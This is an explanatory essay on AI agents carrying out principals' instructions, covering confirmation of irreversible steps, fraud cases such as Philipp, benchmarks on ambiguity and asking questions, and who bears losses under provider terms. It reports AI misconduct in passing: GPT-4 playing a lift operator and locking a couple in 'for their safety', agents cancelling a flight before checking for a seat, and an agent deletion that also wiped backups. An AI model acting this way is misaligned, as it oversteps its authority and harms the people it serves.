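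Fixed rules can be too broad, though. If the AI agent had to confirm every deletion, the manager would have to approve the removal of every duplicate file, and she would go back to clicking "yes" out of habit. The rule should apply only to acts that are hard to reverse and would cause serious loss if mistaken. An unwanted calendar entry takes a few seconds to delete, so the AI agent can add an entry without asking and mention it later.

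An AI agent can often do most of the work before it reaches the irreversible step. It can save an email as a draft, or move the old files to a folder that empties after thirty days. For the paper, it can check the price, fill the online basket and send the manager a link. She can then see exactly what she would be buying, which is usually easier to judge than a description, and if she approves, very little time is lost.

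Some suppliers let customers cancel within a day. Suppose this supplier does, without charge, and the manager reads a message in time on nine days out of ten. The AI agent can then order cartons and tell her at once. Wrongly ordering cartons costs $100 only when she misses the message, which is $10 on average. At an 80% chance that she means cartons, the expected loss falls from $20 to $2, plus $2 for the time she spends reading the message, for a total of $4. Asking first would cost $2 less if she could answer before the deadline. If she can't, ordering cartons with a right to cancel is much better than ordering reams, which has an expected cost of $12, and it also gets her what she probably wants.

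In a case before the Singapore High Court (2000), a bank tried to reach a customer to verify that he had signed a cheque. It couldn't reach him, so it paid a third party the money over the counter. When it reached him later that day, he said that he had not issued the cheque. If the bank had waited a few hours, it would have learned this before paying. A bank can't hold every cheque until it reaches the customer, because it owes him prompt payment of the genuine ones. But an AI agent buying office paper seldom has to act that promptly, so it can usually wait for confirmation.

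The AI agent also needs to know whether a step really is reversible. A supplier may promise free cancellation and then dispatch the order within the hour, and a recipient may read an email before the sender recalls it. PocketOS had backups that should have made the deletion recoverable, but the deletion removed them too. If the AI agent hasn't checked how it would undo a step, it should treat the step as final.

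### When the principal confirms a mistake

All of this assumes that the manager knows the right answer. The events behind *Philipp* show what can happen when she doesn't. In early 2018 a man telephoned Dr Robin Philipp and claimed to be working for Britain's financial regulator, with the National Crime Agency, on a fraud investigation. He convinced Dr Philipp and his wife Fiona that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts". Dr Philipp transferred £950,000 from his investments to his wife's account at Barclays. On 10 March the couple went to a branch, where she ordered a payment of £400,000 to a company's account in the United Arab Emirates. Three days later she ordered another of £300,000.

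Before each payment, the bank phoned Mrs Philipp to ask whether she had made the request and wished to proceed. She said yes both times. The couple lost the £700,000, most of their life savings.

Mrs Philipp argued that the bank should not have paid if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was deceiving her. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Philipp* (2023), she lost on this point because her instruction was clear and came from her, so the bank had nothing to clarify or verify. That is plainly right about the meaning of her instruction, which the bank understood perfectly. She meant to send £400,000 to that account, and her answers on the telephone were true, but she was mistaken about who would receive the money and why.

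Asking the principal to confirm an instruction clears up a misunderstanding of it, because she knows what she meant. It doesn't help if she is still mistaken about the facts when she answers, which is why the manager who thought her stockroom was empty needed to be told about the 40 reams.

New information doesn't always change a principal's mind. A police officer visited the Philipps on 5 March, before either payment, and told them she believed someone was defrauding them. The fraudster persuaded them not to cooperate with her. One call to Dr Philipp seemed to come from the National Crime Agency's number, and another from the officer's own mobile phone. The officer visited again on 15 March, with a colleague, and again failed to persuade them. Leggatt called the fraud a "particularly egregious example" of its type, so it isn't a fair test of ordinary warnings. Still, an AI agent that passes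 on a warning can't assume that the principal will believe it.

A block on the account saved the remaining £250,000. The police contacted the bank on 16 March, and the bank froze the account at once. When Mrs Philipp tried to make a third payment on 19 March, the branch refused. She and her husband then phoned the fraud department and falsely claimed that they would lose a contract unless the money went out that day. If the bank had relied on her confirmation a third time, it would probably have paid.

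The law suggests that an AI agent should not refuse an instruction every time it suspects that someone has deceived its principal. Leggatt describes a New Zealand case in which a bank withheld a payment because it reasonably believed that paying would assist a breach of trust. There was no evidence of wrongdoing, and the Supreme Court of New Zealand held that the bank's reasonable belief was no defence to its customer's claim. An AI agent that overrode clear orders on suspicion would also stop some payments that its principal had good reason to make, and would take away the control that makes her the principal.

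The parties can agree on something different in advance. Leggatt accepted that a bank and its customer could agree to an express term under which the bank would not pay if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had tricked the customer. The manager could give her AI agent a simpler instruction while nobody is pressing her for money, telling it to hold any payment above $1,000 to a new recipient for 24 hours and notify a named colleague. The AI agent would then be obeying her when it held a payment, even if she demanded that it go out at once. The same delay should apply to any change in the instruction, because a fraudster who can talk her into a payment can also talk her into switching off the hold.

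## What tests show about how AI systems read and query instructions

To follow the legal rules on reading and confirming instructions, an AI agent must be able to work out what somebody probably meant and recognize when it doesn't know. Researchers have usually tested these abilities separately. Some have measured how well language models infer unstated meaning, and others have measured whether models ask a question when they should.

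### Predicting a hidden term

Arbel and Hoffman hid negotiated terms of real contracts, starting with three agreements from American court files, which AI models were unlikely to have seen in training. In one, a manufacturer agreed to supply a tea company with bottles. Arbel and Hoffman wrote a dispute in which the tea company says it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles, the manufacturer makes them, and the tea company refuses to take them. Readers saw the whole contract except the inventory clause and chose one of four answers on whether the tea company had to pay. The tea company did have to pay, because the hidden clause covered bottles made in response to a forecast as well as a purchase order.

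The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, each run twenty times. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The public scored 55%, the lawyers 59%, and the models 88%. The difference between the lawyers and the public was too small to be statistically reliable, but the models did much better than all the human groups. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score, and the weakest model, GLM 5.1, scored 70%.

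The exception was the bottle contract, on which the models only matched the public. The lawyers did worse than either, mostly because they assumed that the tea company owed nothing without a signed purchase order. That is a good guess about supply contracts in general, but these two companies had agreed otherwise. A follow-up question was what the manufacturer could charge. The hidden clause let the manufacturer choose between the current market price and the cost of materials plus storage. In all 84 runs where a model correctly answered that the tea company must pay, it then got the price wrong, 81 times by choosing the contract price printed in the first section.

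Much of the models' success came from knowing what such contracts usually provide. When Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the contract's title, accuracy fell to 68%. Accuracy hardly changed for the bottles or for a lawyer's fee agreement, but it dropped almost to chance for a rapper's booking agreement. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that general expectations explain about two-thirds of the models' success and the contract's wording about one-third.

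They then repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with the American securities regulator in 2026. Two of the models had finished training before companies filed 112 of these contracts, so they could not have memorised those 112. Both models did as well on them as on the rest.

| What the models read | Answers right |
|---|---|
| The three original contracts | 88% |
| Only the titles of those contracts | 68% |
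| The same contracts, rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| 119 recent contracts | 87% |
| Of these, contracts whose hidden clause was conventional | 94% |
| Of these, contracts whose hidden clause reversed the usual rule | 60% |

The type of document mattered in the same way. The models were right about 98% of promissory notes, which are mostly standard, but only 76% of employment agreements and 61% of indemnities, which people tend to negotiate.

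### Unusual wishes

The 60% accuracy on unusual clauses matters most to somebody giving an instruction. At these rates, an AI agent would misread about one in sixteen ordinary requests and two in five unusual ones, such as the manager's paper order in the month of the mailing.

The figure is rough because Arbel and Hoffman had a language model decide which clauses were unusual, and the overall percentages imply that it counted only about 22 of the 119 as unusual. They write that the models still beat every group of people on such clauses, but none of those people read the 119 contracts. The lawyers' 59% comes from the three original agreements, so nobody knows how lawyers would have done on the unusual clauses.

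The 60% figure is also probably optimistic for an AI agent, because the models had four answers to choose from, while an instruction comes with no list of possible meanings. In a further test on 145 agreements, Arbel and Hoffman asked models to write the missing clause. Another model graded the attempts, judging 61% correct when the model writing the clause had seen the contract and 53% when it had seen only a description of the dispute.

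Consulting several models would not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and each of those contracts contained a clause that reversed a legal or commercial convention, such as a licence clause that let the holder pass its rights to anybody without permission. On two of the five, all six chose the same wrong answer. An AI agent that polled other models about the paper order in the month of the mailing would probably get the answer "reams" from all of them and become more confident in it.

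The law excuses such an error when the principal gave no sign of what she wanted, but the models also struggled when such signs were present. After Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the three contracts to favour the other side, the models detected the change but still leaned towards the usual answer. Arbel and Hoffman call them "excessively obstinate". An AI agent with the same tendency might read the manager's email about a large mailing and order ten reams anyway, which the law would not excuse.

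### How far hiding a term answers the critics

Arbel and Hoffman designed the experiment partly to answer critics of their earlier proposal that courts use language models to interpret contracts. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein had argued that no experiment could show that such a method was correct, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". If two companies dispute a clause, a researcher cannot look up what they agreed. Surveys show only what other people think the words mean, and past judgments show only what judges decided.

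Hiding a clause gives the test a right answer, because the parties did write one. This works well for terms that people agreed on and could have written down, but not for points they disagreed on or deliberately left open, as Arbel and Hoffman accept. A removed clause is also not quite the same as one that nobody wrote, because the rest of the contract may still refer to it. In the booking agreement, for example, the readers had to predict whether the agency kept its commission after a cancelled show, and another section stated that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission.

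Jonathan Choi criticises models' legal judgements as unstable. He found that they depend heavily on the question's wording and the choice of model. Arbel and Hoffman recalculated his results for GPT-4.1. On two of his five legal questions, the model reversed its verdict in at most 3% of 2,000 rewordings, but on two others it did so in roughly 30% to 50%. They reply that these were among the most contested questions that reach appeal courts, and that people's answers vary at least as much.

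Both replies are reasonable for a court, which can make each side disclose its prompt and try several others. But the manager types one sentence, and the AI agent acts on it. If equivalent wordings would have produced cartons a third of the time, it matters little to her that human clerks also disagree.

Instructions are easier to test than contracts in one respect. The person who gave the instruction usually knows what she meant and has no reason to misreport it before anything has gone wrong. A provider could ask a sample of users to write down privately what they want, have its AI agent predict this from the instruction and the files, and compare the two. The test would need to include many unusual requests, because success on ordinary ones could hide failures on the rest.

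### Fifty-six rules and five judges

Standing instructions raise a different problem, because an AI agent has to apply the same words to situations their author never considered. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how far AI models agree when they apply such instructions. It took 56 rules that Anthropic had published for its Claude models and rephrased them as commands, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether replies from real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

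The five judges often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the replies. For two rules, including one that requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented on more than 85% of the replies.

He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of judges who say that a reply complies, the entropy is

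−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The disagreement score is zero when the judges are unanimous, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. The researchers averaged it over 5,000 replies for each of the five most disputed rules. They then told all the judges to use the same method of reading and measured it again.

The researchers tried twelve methods borrowed from the way American courts read statutes. One keeps narrowly to the text, one reads broadly for the purpose, and ten come from traditional maxims. Without a method, the judges' disagreement was at or near its highest for all five rules, so agreeing on a method usually helped. But no method helped every time. Most of the twelve worked for a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one did more good than harm, because the others made the judges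 disagree about replies they had previously agreed on.

Without a method for interpreting the rules, all five models leaned towards the broad reading, though less so on some rules than on others. In an extreme example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 was playing a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When told that a deadly virus was spreading outside, it locked a couple in the lift for their own safety.

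If an AI agent for office purchases has the same tendency, the effect will depend on the instruction. A broad reading of a $100 limit would stop the agent from splitting orders to get around it, as the employer wants, but a broad reading of "buy in bulk where sensible" would push it towards buying whole cartons. An employer who cares about the difference can't rely on the model's default and has to explain the purpose of each instruction.

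Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement much more, although the researchers tested this differently. They had a single judge model apply each of the twelve methods in turn, as if it were twelve readers. Another model then reworded five rules until the readings converged. Average entropy fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10.

Some of that agreement came from making the rules less demanding. One rule originally required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but the new version only forbids it to "promote or condone" them. Readers could disagree about whether a cake recipe broke the old rule, since it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly satisfies the new one. Most of the seven people who checked the final revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. A lawyer would probably see one, because the new rule drops the duty to speak out against these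 practices.

AI agents can also agree and be wrong, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If five AI agents all wrongly ordered reams in the month of the mailing, their entropy would be zero. Disagreement is still a useful warning. If an AI agent finds several readings of "ten of the usual" that lead to different purchases, it has found an ambiguity and can ask about it. This check would miss the manager's unusual wish, because every reading of her order would lead to reams.

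### Noticing an ambiguity and asking about it

An AI agent that has noticed an ambiguity may still not mention it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this with 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models first answered the questions and then, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

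When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, GPT-4.1 recognised 75.5% of the ambiguous ones. When it received the same ambiguous questions without being asked to judge them, it asked for clarification 0.3% of the time, or on about two questions in 575. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked more often than any other model tested, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, but it asked slightly more often about clear ones.

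Su and Cardie's conclusion that the models know about the ambiguity but don't show it overstates how well the models detected it. GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the clear questions ambiguous. Averaging each model's accuracy on the clear and the ambiguous questions gives a score between 51% and 62%, where guessing would score 50%. If GPT-4.1 had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have queried more than half of the clear ones, which most users would have found intolerable. These models needed to be better at noticing ambiguity and more willing to ask about it.

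The models asked even less often when they were given extra information. When Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages with each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from asking about 2.3% of ambiguous questions to asking about 0.3%. The passages made the answers more accurate but did not help most of the models recognise ambiguity. An AI agent that opens an order history may likewise take finding something there as a sign that the matter is settled.

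The test has limits as a guide to AI agents. A wrong answer about a film costs nothing, and a reply that named all three actresses would have counted as a plain answer, although it deals with the ambiguity well. The models are also old, mostly from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. (The text describes the two Claude models as version 3.5, but one of the tables lists version 4.5.)

### Missing details in longer tasks

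Newer models ask questions much more often when they have a simple way to do it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that AI agents could already do at least partly, removed one or two details from the instructions, and ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing details mattered. The resulting 285 incomplete tasks came from three collections, covering software tool use, office work in a simulated company, and code repair. The agents could question a simulated user who knew the missing details.

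| Model | Software tools | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

The table gives the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question. Asking often improved results. With complete instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every software-tool task. When details were missing, it succeeded on 47% of the tasks if it couldn't ask questions and 78% if it could. On code repair, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely asked about code, stayed at 79%.

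GPT-5.2 also asked unnecessary questions. It asked in 81% of attempts, but agents could reliably complete 35 of the 100 code-repair tasks without the missing detail, so it must have asked questions on some of those 35. A language model that reviewed the transcripts found excessive questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

Pu and colleagues then varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. It asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, 186 with no such note, and 124 when told that the user was a very busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Its average score was 25.6, 23.3 and 16.7 percentage points higher, respectively, than when it could not ask at all. The increase from 124 to 186 questions therefore added 6.6 points, while the increase from 186 to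 266 added only 2.3.

This is roughly how an AI agent should behave if it weighs the inconvenience of a question against the harm of an error. It also means a provider can change how often its AI agent asks by adding one sentence that the user never sees. But the experiment doesn't show that Sonnet was weighing the two, because the notes also included instructions, such as "Do not guess" in the note about the waiting user.

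The simulated user always replied and always knew the answer, while a real manager may be in a meeting or misread the question. Pu and colleagues studied missing information rather than words with two meanings, which are the difficulty with the paper order. One of their side experiments comes closer. Instead of deleting a detail, they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". They found that this could be harder for an agent than a deletion, because the agent often made a confident assumption about which file the user meant but noticed a missing detail more easily. "The usual paper" is a similarly vague phrase.

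### When the answer arrives

A question also has to come early enough for the answer to be useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 of the same incomplete tasks and supplied the missing detail at a chosen moment, from 10% to 90% of the way through the usual number of steps. They could then measure how useful an answer was at each point, whether or not the agent would have asked for it.

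They reasoned that an answer loses value as the agent commits itself. If V(t) is the value of the answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the steps so far that depended on the missing detail, then

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

If 60% of the steps an agent has taken so far depended on a missing detail, an answer supplying that detail keeps at most 40% of its original value. Nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal, so an answer about the goal should lose its value quickly, and sooner than an answer about which file to use.

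The results on software-tool tasks fitted this well. When the missing detail was the goal, agents that never learned it succeeded on 40% of tasks, and agents that knew it from the start succeeded on 80%. Agents told the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded on 78%, but those told 30% of the way through succeeded on 50%, and by 70% of the way through, telling them no longer helped. When the missing detail was a source of data, supplying it helped less, and the benefit lasted until about halfway.

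Gulati and colleagues also state that an answer after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than no answer, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes mainly from the data-source tasks, where the success rate was 25% with a very late answer and 33% with none, a difference of about two cases in 28. In code repair, even the latest answers about the goal raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. The formula assumes that an agent can't undo its earlier steps, but a programmer who learns the goal late can rewrite the code.

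In a separate test of 300 sessions of office work, the agents decided when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. That is probably true for long jobs in general, but the office tasks are weak evidence for it, because the timing of an answer about the goal had made no reliable difference there.

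Buying paper takes only a few steps, and the one that matters is placing the order. If the manager asks the AI agent to organise the whole mailing, the agent should first find out who will receive it. It can ask about envelopes later.

### Telling when not to act

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other is identical except for one change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous request or two records that contradict each other, so the agent should refuse or ask. The agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly. This avoids favouring a model that always asks, as counting only questions would, or one that never stops, as counting only finished tasks would.

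Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of cases. In each pair, the agent should act in one case and not in the other, and it must get both right to score. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts with probability p regardless of the case gets a pair right with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 got fewer than half. Models that were better at completing tasks were not much better at stopping when they should.

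Some agents noticed the problem only after they had acted. When a user told them to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled first and then found no suitable seat. They reported this accurately, but the user needed to know before the cancellation and now had no flight. A careful representative would have checked for a seat first, without asking anybody.

The pairs also have weaknesses. Language models wrote the tasks and built the simulated systems, each agent attempted each task only once, and another model judged the replies, though three people who checked a sample of 100 pairs found between 94% and 98% of them well designed. The scoring also treats asking as either right or wrong, without weighing the burden of a question, so it can't show whether an agent asks more readily when an error would do more harm.

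### Between noticing and asking

Su and Cardie found what looks like a simple tendency not to ask questions. They suggest that training causes it, because training rewards answers that people find helpful and does little to reward expressions of doubt. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with Deng and colleagues' attempt to train a model by rewarding questions whose answers reveal what the user wants.

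Reluctance to ask describes the newer models less well. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every attempt on one set of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash, given the same means of asking, never asked on another set. The rates also depend on the set-up. On office tasks from the same collection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of attempts in Pu and colleagues' experiment and in 23% of sessions in Gulati and colleagues', which used fewer tasks. The newer models are all poor at telling which doubts are worth a question, and they often ask too late.

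It is harder to tell how often these agents notice an ambiguity and proceed anyway. Su and Cardie asked their models directly whether each question was ambiguous, but the experiments with agents mainly recorded what the agents did. An agent that guessed silently may have noticed the ambiguity and ignored it, or never noticed it. Reading its reasoning would not show which happened, since models often leave out what influenced them. A provider needs to know, because different instructions may be enough to fix an agent that notices and guesses, but one that never notices needs better ways of detecting ambiguity.

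The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both in the paired test. Their developers have since released stronger ones. In the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, success at tasks was largely separate from stopping at the right time, so a newer model's higher scores on other tests are not good evidence that it asks better questions.

A provider can run the same kind of test on its own product. In one version of the paper order, the file would hold twelve orders for reams, and the AI agent should buy reams without asking. In the other, it would hold six orders for reams and six for cartons, and the agent should ask. If it buys reams both times, the provider has found the fault before any customer pays for unwanted paper.

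## Who bears the loss

Tests will not catch every error. Suppose the manager wanted ten reams for $60, but her AI agent ordered ten cartons, and the supplier has delivered them with a bill for $500. If the office has no use for the other ninety reams, somebody has to bear the extra $440. If it would eventually use them, it would end up slightly better off, because the paper cost $5 a ream instead of $6.

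The first claim is the supplier's claim against the office for payment. If the office has to pay, it can try to recover the loss from the provider or, if it paid by card, from the card issuer. The law on the supplier's claim is much older and clearer than the law on the other two claims.

### The supplier's claim against the office

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers contracts made by software. Under the Massachusetts General Court's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, two automated systems can form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions or the terms. The same rule applies when a system deals with a person, such as the supplier's clerk. According to the Act's official comment, the necessary intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine". Another section attributes a record to a person if it was that person's act. Under its comment,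 this includes the acts of the person's software tools, such as a computer that sends a purchase order when stock levels fall within set parameters.

The federal E-SIGN Act, in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* (2004), is more limited. A court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because software helped to make it, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN therefore removes one objection to the contract, but whether the software's action is attributable to that person depends on other law. This matters mostly in New York, which has not adopted the uniform act. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that courts there might apply E-SIGN or borrow from the uniform act.

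These statutes establish that a contract can exist, but they leave its terms to ordinary contract law. The order for "10 cartons, $500" has only one reasonable meaning, so the contract is for cartons. Proskauer criticizes the comment about programming and use because it seems to assume that the software's programmer and its user want the same thing. The supplier can't see whether they do, so this argument serves the manager better against the provider than against the supplier.

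Agency law usually produces the same result. If a careful representative could have read her instruction as an order for cartons, the AI agent had actual authority to buy them, as in *Ireland v. Livingston*. If not, apparent authority may still bind the office, depending on what the office did, not on what its AI agent claimed it could do. An office that connected the AI agent to its account with the supplier and paid every bill for a year has led the supplier to believe that orders for paper from that account are genuine. Apparent authority might not cover an order for $40,000 of furniture, or even the $500 order if the office had told the supplier that its AI agent could spend no more than $100 at a time. A private limit would not protect the office, because the supplier couldn't see it.

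A judge who thinks that only a person can be a representative could treat the AI agent as the office's tool and still make the office pay. There is also a practical reason to make the office pay. When a human representative makes a contract without authority, the other side can usually sue him for implying that he had it. Software has no money and makes no promises, so a supplier who could not hold the office to the order might have nobody to sue except a provider it has never dealt with.

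It seems fair for an innocent supplier to win. The supplier received a plain order and packed the boxes without seeing the instruction behind it, whereas the office chose the AI agent and could have limited its spending. If the office could cancel by showing that its agent had misread a private message, it could keep the paper when prices rose and use the message to cancel when they fell.

### Air Canada's chatbot

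A company that argues its software acted on its own behalf has a weak case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 in total and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the application.

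Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The customer, Moffatt, received $650.88 in damages, the difference between the price paid and the reduced fares, plus interest and fees.

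The decision is a limited precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving somebody false information), so the tribunal did not decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never produced. But the tribunal's reasoning on responsibility is hard to fault, and it applies to buyers as well as sellers. An office that lets an AI agent place its orders can't avoid responsibility to the supplier by claiming that the software was a separate entity.

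### When the supplier should have noticed

The supplier can lose its claim if it knew or had reason to know that the order was a mistake, provided the other conditions for cancelling a contract are met. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood give the example of an AI agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel has no reason to suspect a mistake from the booking alone. But if the agent added a note that the guest was coming for the conference in Paris, Texas, anybody who read it would see the mistake.

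Stern and Greenwood leave open whether the hotel should have known. If a clerk would normally have read such notes, the hotel should not be better off because it replaced the clerk with software that ignores them. The Ontario court took a similar view of the bank whose computer could recognise a stopped cheque only by its exact amount. An order for ten cartons with the delivery note "monthly order, ten reams as usual" should likewise put the paper supplier on notice. But *Quoine* shows that knowledge can be hard to prove when nobody on the other side was watching the transaction.

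Stern and Greenwood also suggest that section 10 of the uniform act lets customers reverse their own AI agent's errors if the agent gave them no chance to correct them. This reading seems too broad, since the right covers only errors people make themselves.

Consumers in the European Union often don't need to prove a mistake to undo an online purchase of goods, because they generally have fourteen days to cancel without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. An office buying for its business doesn't have this right and depends on the supplier's returns policy.

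### Keeping the goods

Even if the order did not bind the office at first, the office can make it binding by ratification, which means approving an unauthorized act after the fact. Conduct can count as approval. If the manager sees that the boxes contain a hundred reams, understands that her AI agent ordered them, and starts loading the printer, the office has bought them. If she wants to dispute the order, she should leave the boxes sealed and tell the supplier promptly.

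Stern and Greenwood think a customer who has a chance to correct an error but doesn't has arguably adopted the purchase. That is convincing if she noticed the error. But ratification normally requires knowledge, and if she clicked past the twentieth approval request of the day, she could have learned about the cartons but didn't know about them.

Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, of the American Arbitration Association, devised a much harder case, which Hoffman summarises in his post on Toomey. A company gives an AI agent broad authority to buy supplies. Over one weekend, the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause that requires the company to cover certain losses of the suppliers. On Monday, staff accept goods and pay invoices as usual, without anyone having read the clause.

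Hoffman thinks that ordinary ratification doctrine would bind the company to the clause as well as the purchases. If the company pleaded ignorance, the suppliers would reply that it had been wilfully blind. But wilful blindness usually means suspecting something and avoiding proof of it, and nobody at this company suspected a configuration error. Under the Third Restatement, a ratification does not bind a principal who lacked knowledge of material facts and did not realise it. A principal who knows that she lacks the facts and goes ahead anyway takes the risk.

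Either position could describe the company. Its managers knew that nobody had read the 12,000 contracts, so in a sense they knew that they were ignorant of the terms. But if they had configured the AI agent to refuse such clauses, they had reason to think there were none. The second view seems better for Monday morning, but it becomes much weaker once somebody has reported the error and the company keeps unloading lorries.

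The scale also makes it hard to say what the company should have checked. At five minutes each, reading every contract would take 1,000 hours. If the clause was in all of them, reading one would have revealed it, and a company that reads none of its contracts is at least careless. But if the clause was in only 1%, a random sample of 100 contracts would miss it about 37% of the time.

A principal must also ratify the whole contract or none of it. It can't keep the goods and reject the clause, because the supplier may have set its price with the clause in mind. That rule is sensible for a single shipment of paper. But a manufacturer that needs Monday's deliveries to keep its factories running can't realistically send them all back, so accepting them is weak evidence that it approved of the clause.

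A court could make more progress by looking at what each supplier had reason to believe. If the clause is common in the trade, and the company had held out its AI agent as able to agree terms, apparent authority would probably bind the company without ratification. If a supplier knew that this company had always refused the clause, that supplier had reason to doubt that the AI agent could accept it. The answer might differ between suppliers, which would be inconvenient with hundreds of them, but it would not depend on what the company supposedly meant by accepting a delivery.

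### What providers' terms say

If the office has to pay the supplier, the manager will next look at her contract with the AI provider. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, have a section on "dots", the company's personal AI agents. Users are responsible for what dots do and for purchases made on the users' behalf. Users must also supervise the dots, give "appropriate purchase guidance", monitor their own accounts, and promptly report any errors to the bank or payment provider. The section does not distinguish between an instruction the user wrote badly and one the software misread.

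Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly make users responsible for "all Actions", meaning what the software does on their behalf. Users accept that actions may contain errors or not operate as they intended, and that they should not rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. This advice is reasonable for an answer, which a user can check before she uses it. But an AI agent has usually made a purchase by the time she can check it, so she can follow the advice only by approving each purchase beforehand.

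OpenAI and Anthropic both provide their services "as is" and limit what they will pay. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit a user's recovery to $100 or the previous twelve months' fees for the service, whichever is greater. Anthropic excludes liability for both direct and indirect losses as far as the law allows, then caps any remaining liability at $100 or the previous six months' fees, whichever is greater. For somebody who has paid $20 a month for a year, the caps come to $240 and $120, so neither would cover the $440.

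A dispute over $440 is also hardly worth a lawyer's time. OpenAI requires most American users to arbitrate disputes unless they opt out within 30 days, though they can still take individual claims to a small claims court. They can't sue as a group. Finding out why an AI agent tends to choose cartons would cost too much for one customer with $440 at stake, but a thousand customers could share the expense.

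The provider that sold her the AI agent may have little room to offer better terms. Many providers rent a language model from another company, and Stern and Greenwood found that many model suppliers push a great deal of liability onto them, sometimes without a cap. Hoffman lists others who may be drawn into a dispute over one failed purchase, including the makers of the software tools and the payment processor. If their contracts don't settle who pays, each party can blame another.

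### How far the law limits these terms

Proskauer expects courts to start with the provider's terms when they allocate losses. A user who has to pay the seller may be able to recover from the developer if the terms don't prevent it. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms that a website hid from its users, or that are unconscionable. California law, which governs OpenAI's terms, also does not let a party exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, but an AI agent's misreading of "the usual" is neither. In much of the United States, a conspicuous "as is" clause can remove implied warranties, so the manager would probably have to argue that the terms were unconscionable.

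Consumers have stronger rights in Britain and the European Union. In Britain, a business can't exclude its duty to perform a consumer service with reasonable care and skill. In the European Union, a digital service supplied to a consumer must generally be fit for its usual purposes, and the contract can't remove that protection. The consumer terms of Anthropic's Irish company also make users responsible for "all Actions", but such a clause can't override these rights. A consumer who asked for "ten reams" and got ten cartons would have a good argument that the service was faulty. The argument would be weaker if the consumer had asked for "ten of the usual" and a file supported both readings, because a competent human assistant might have made the same choice.

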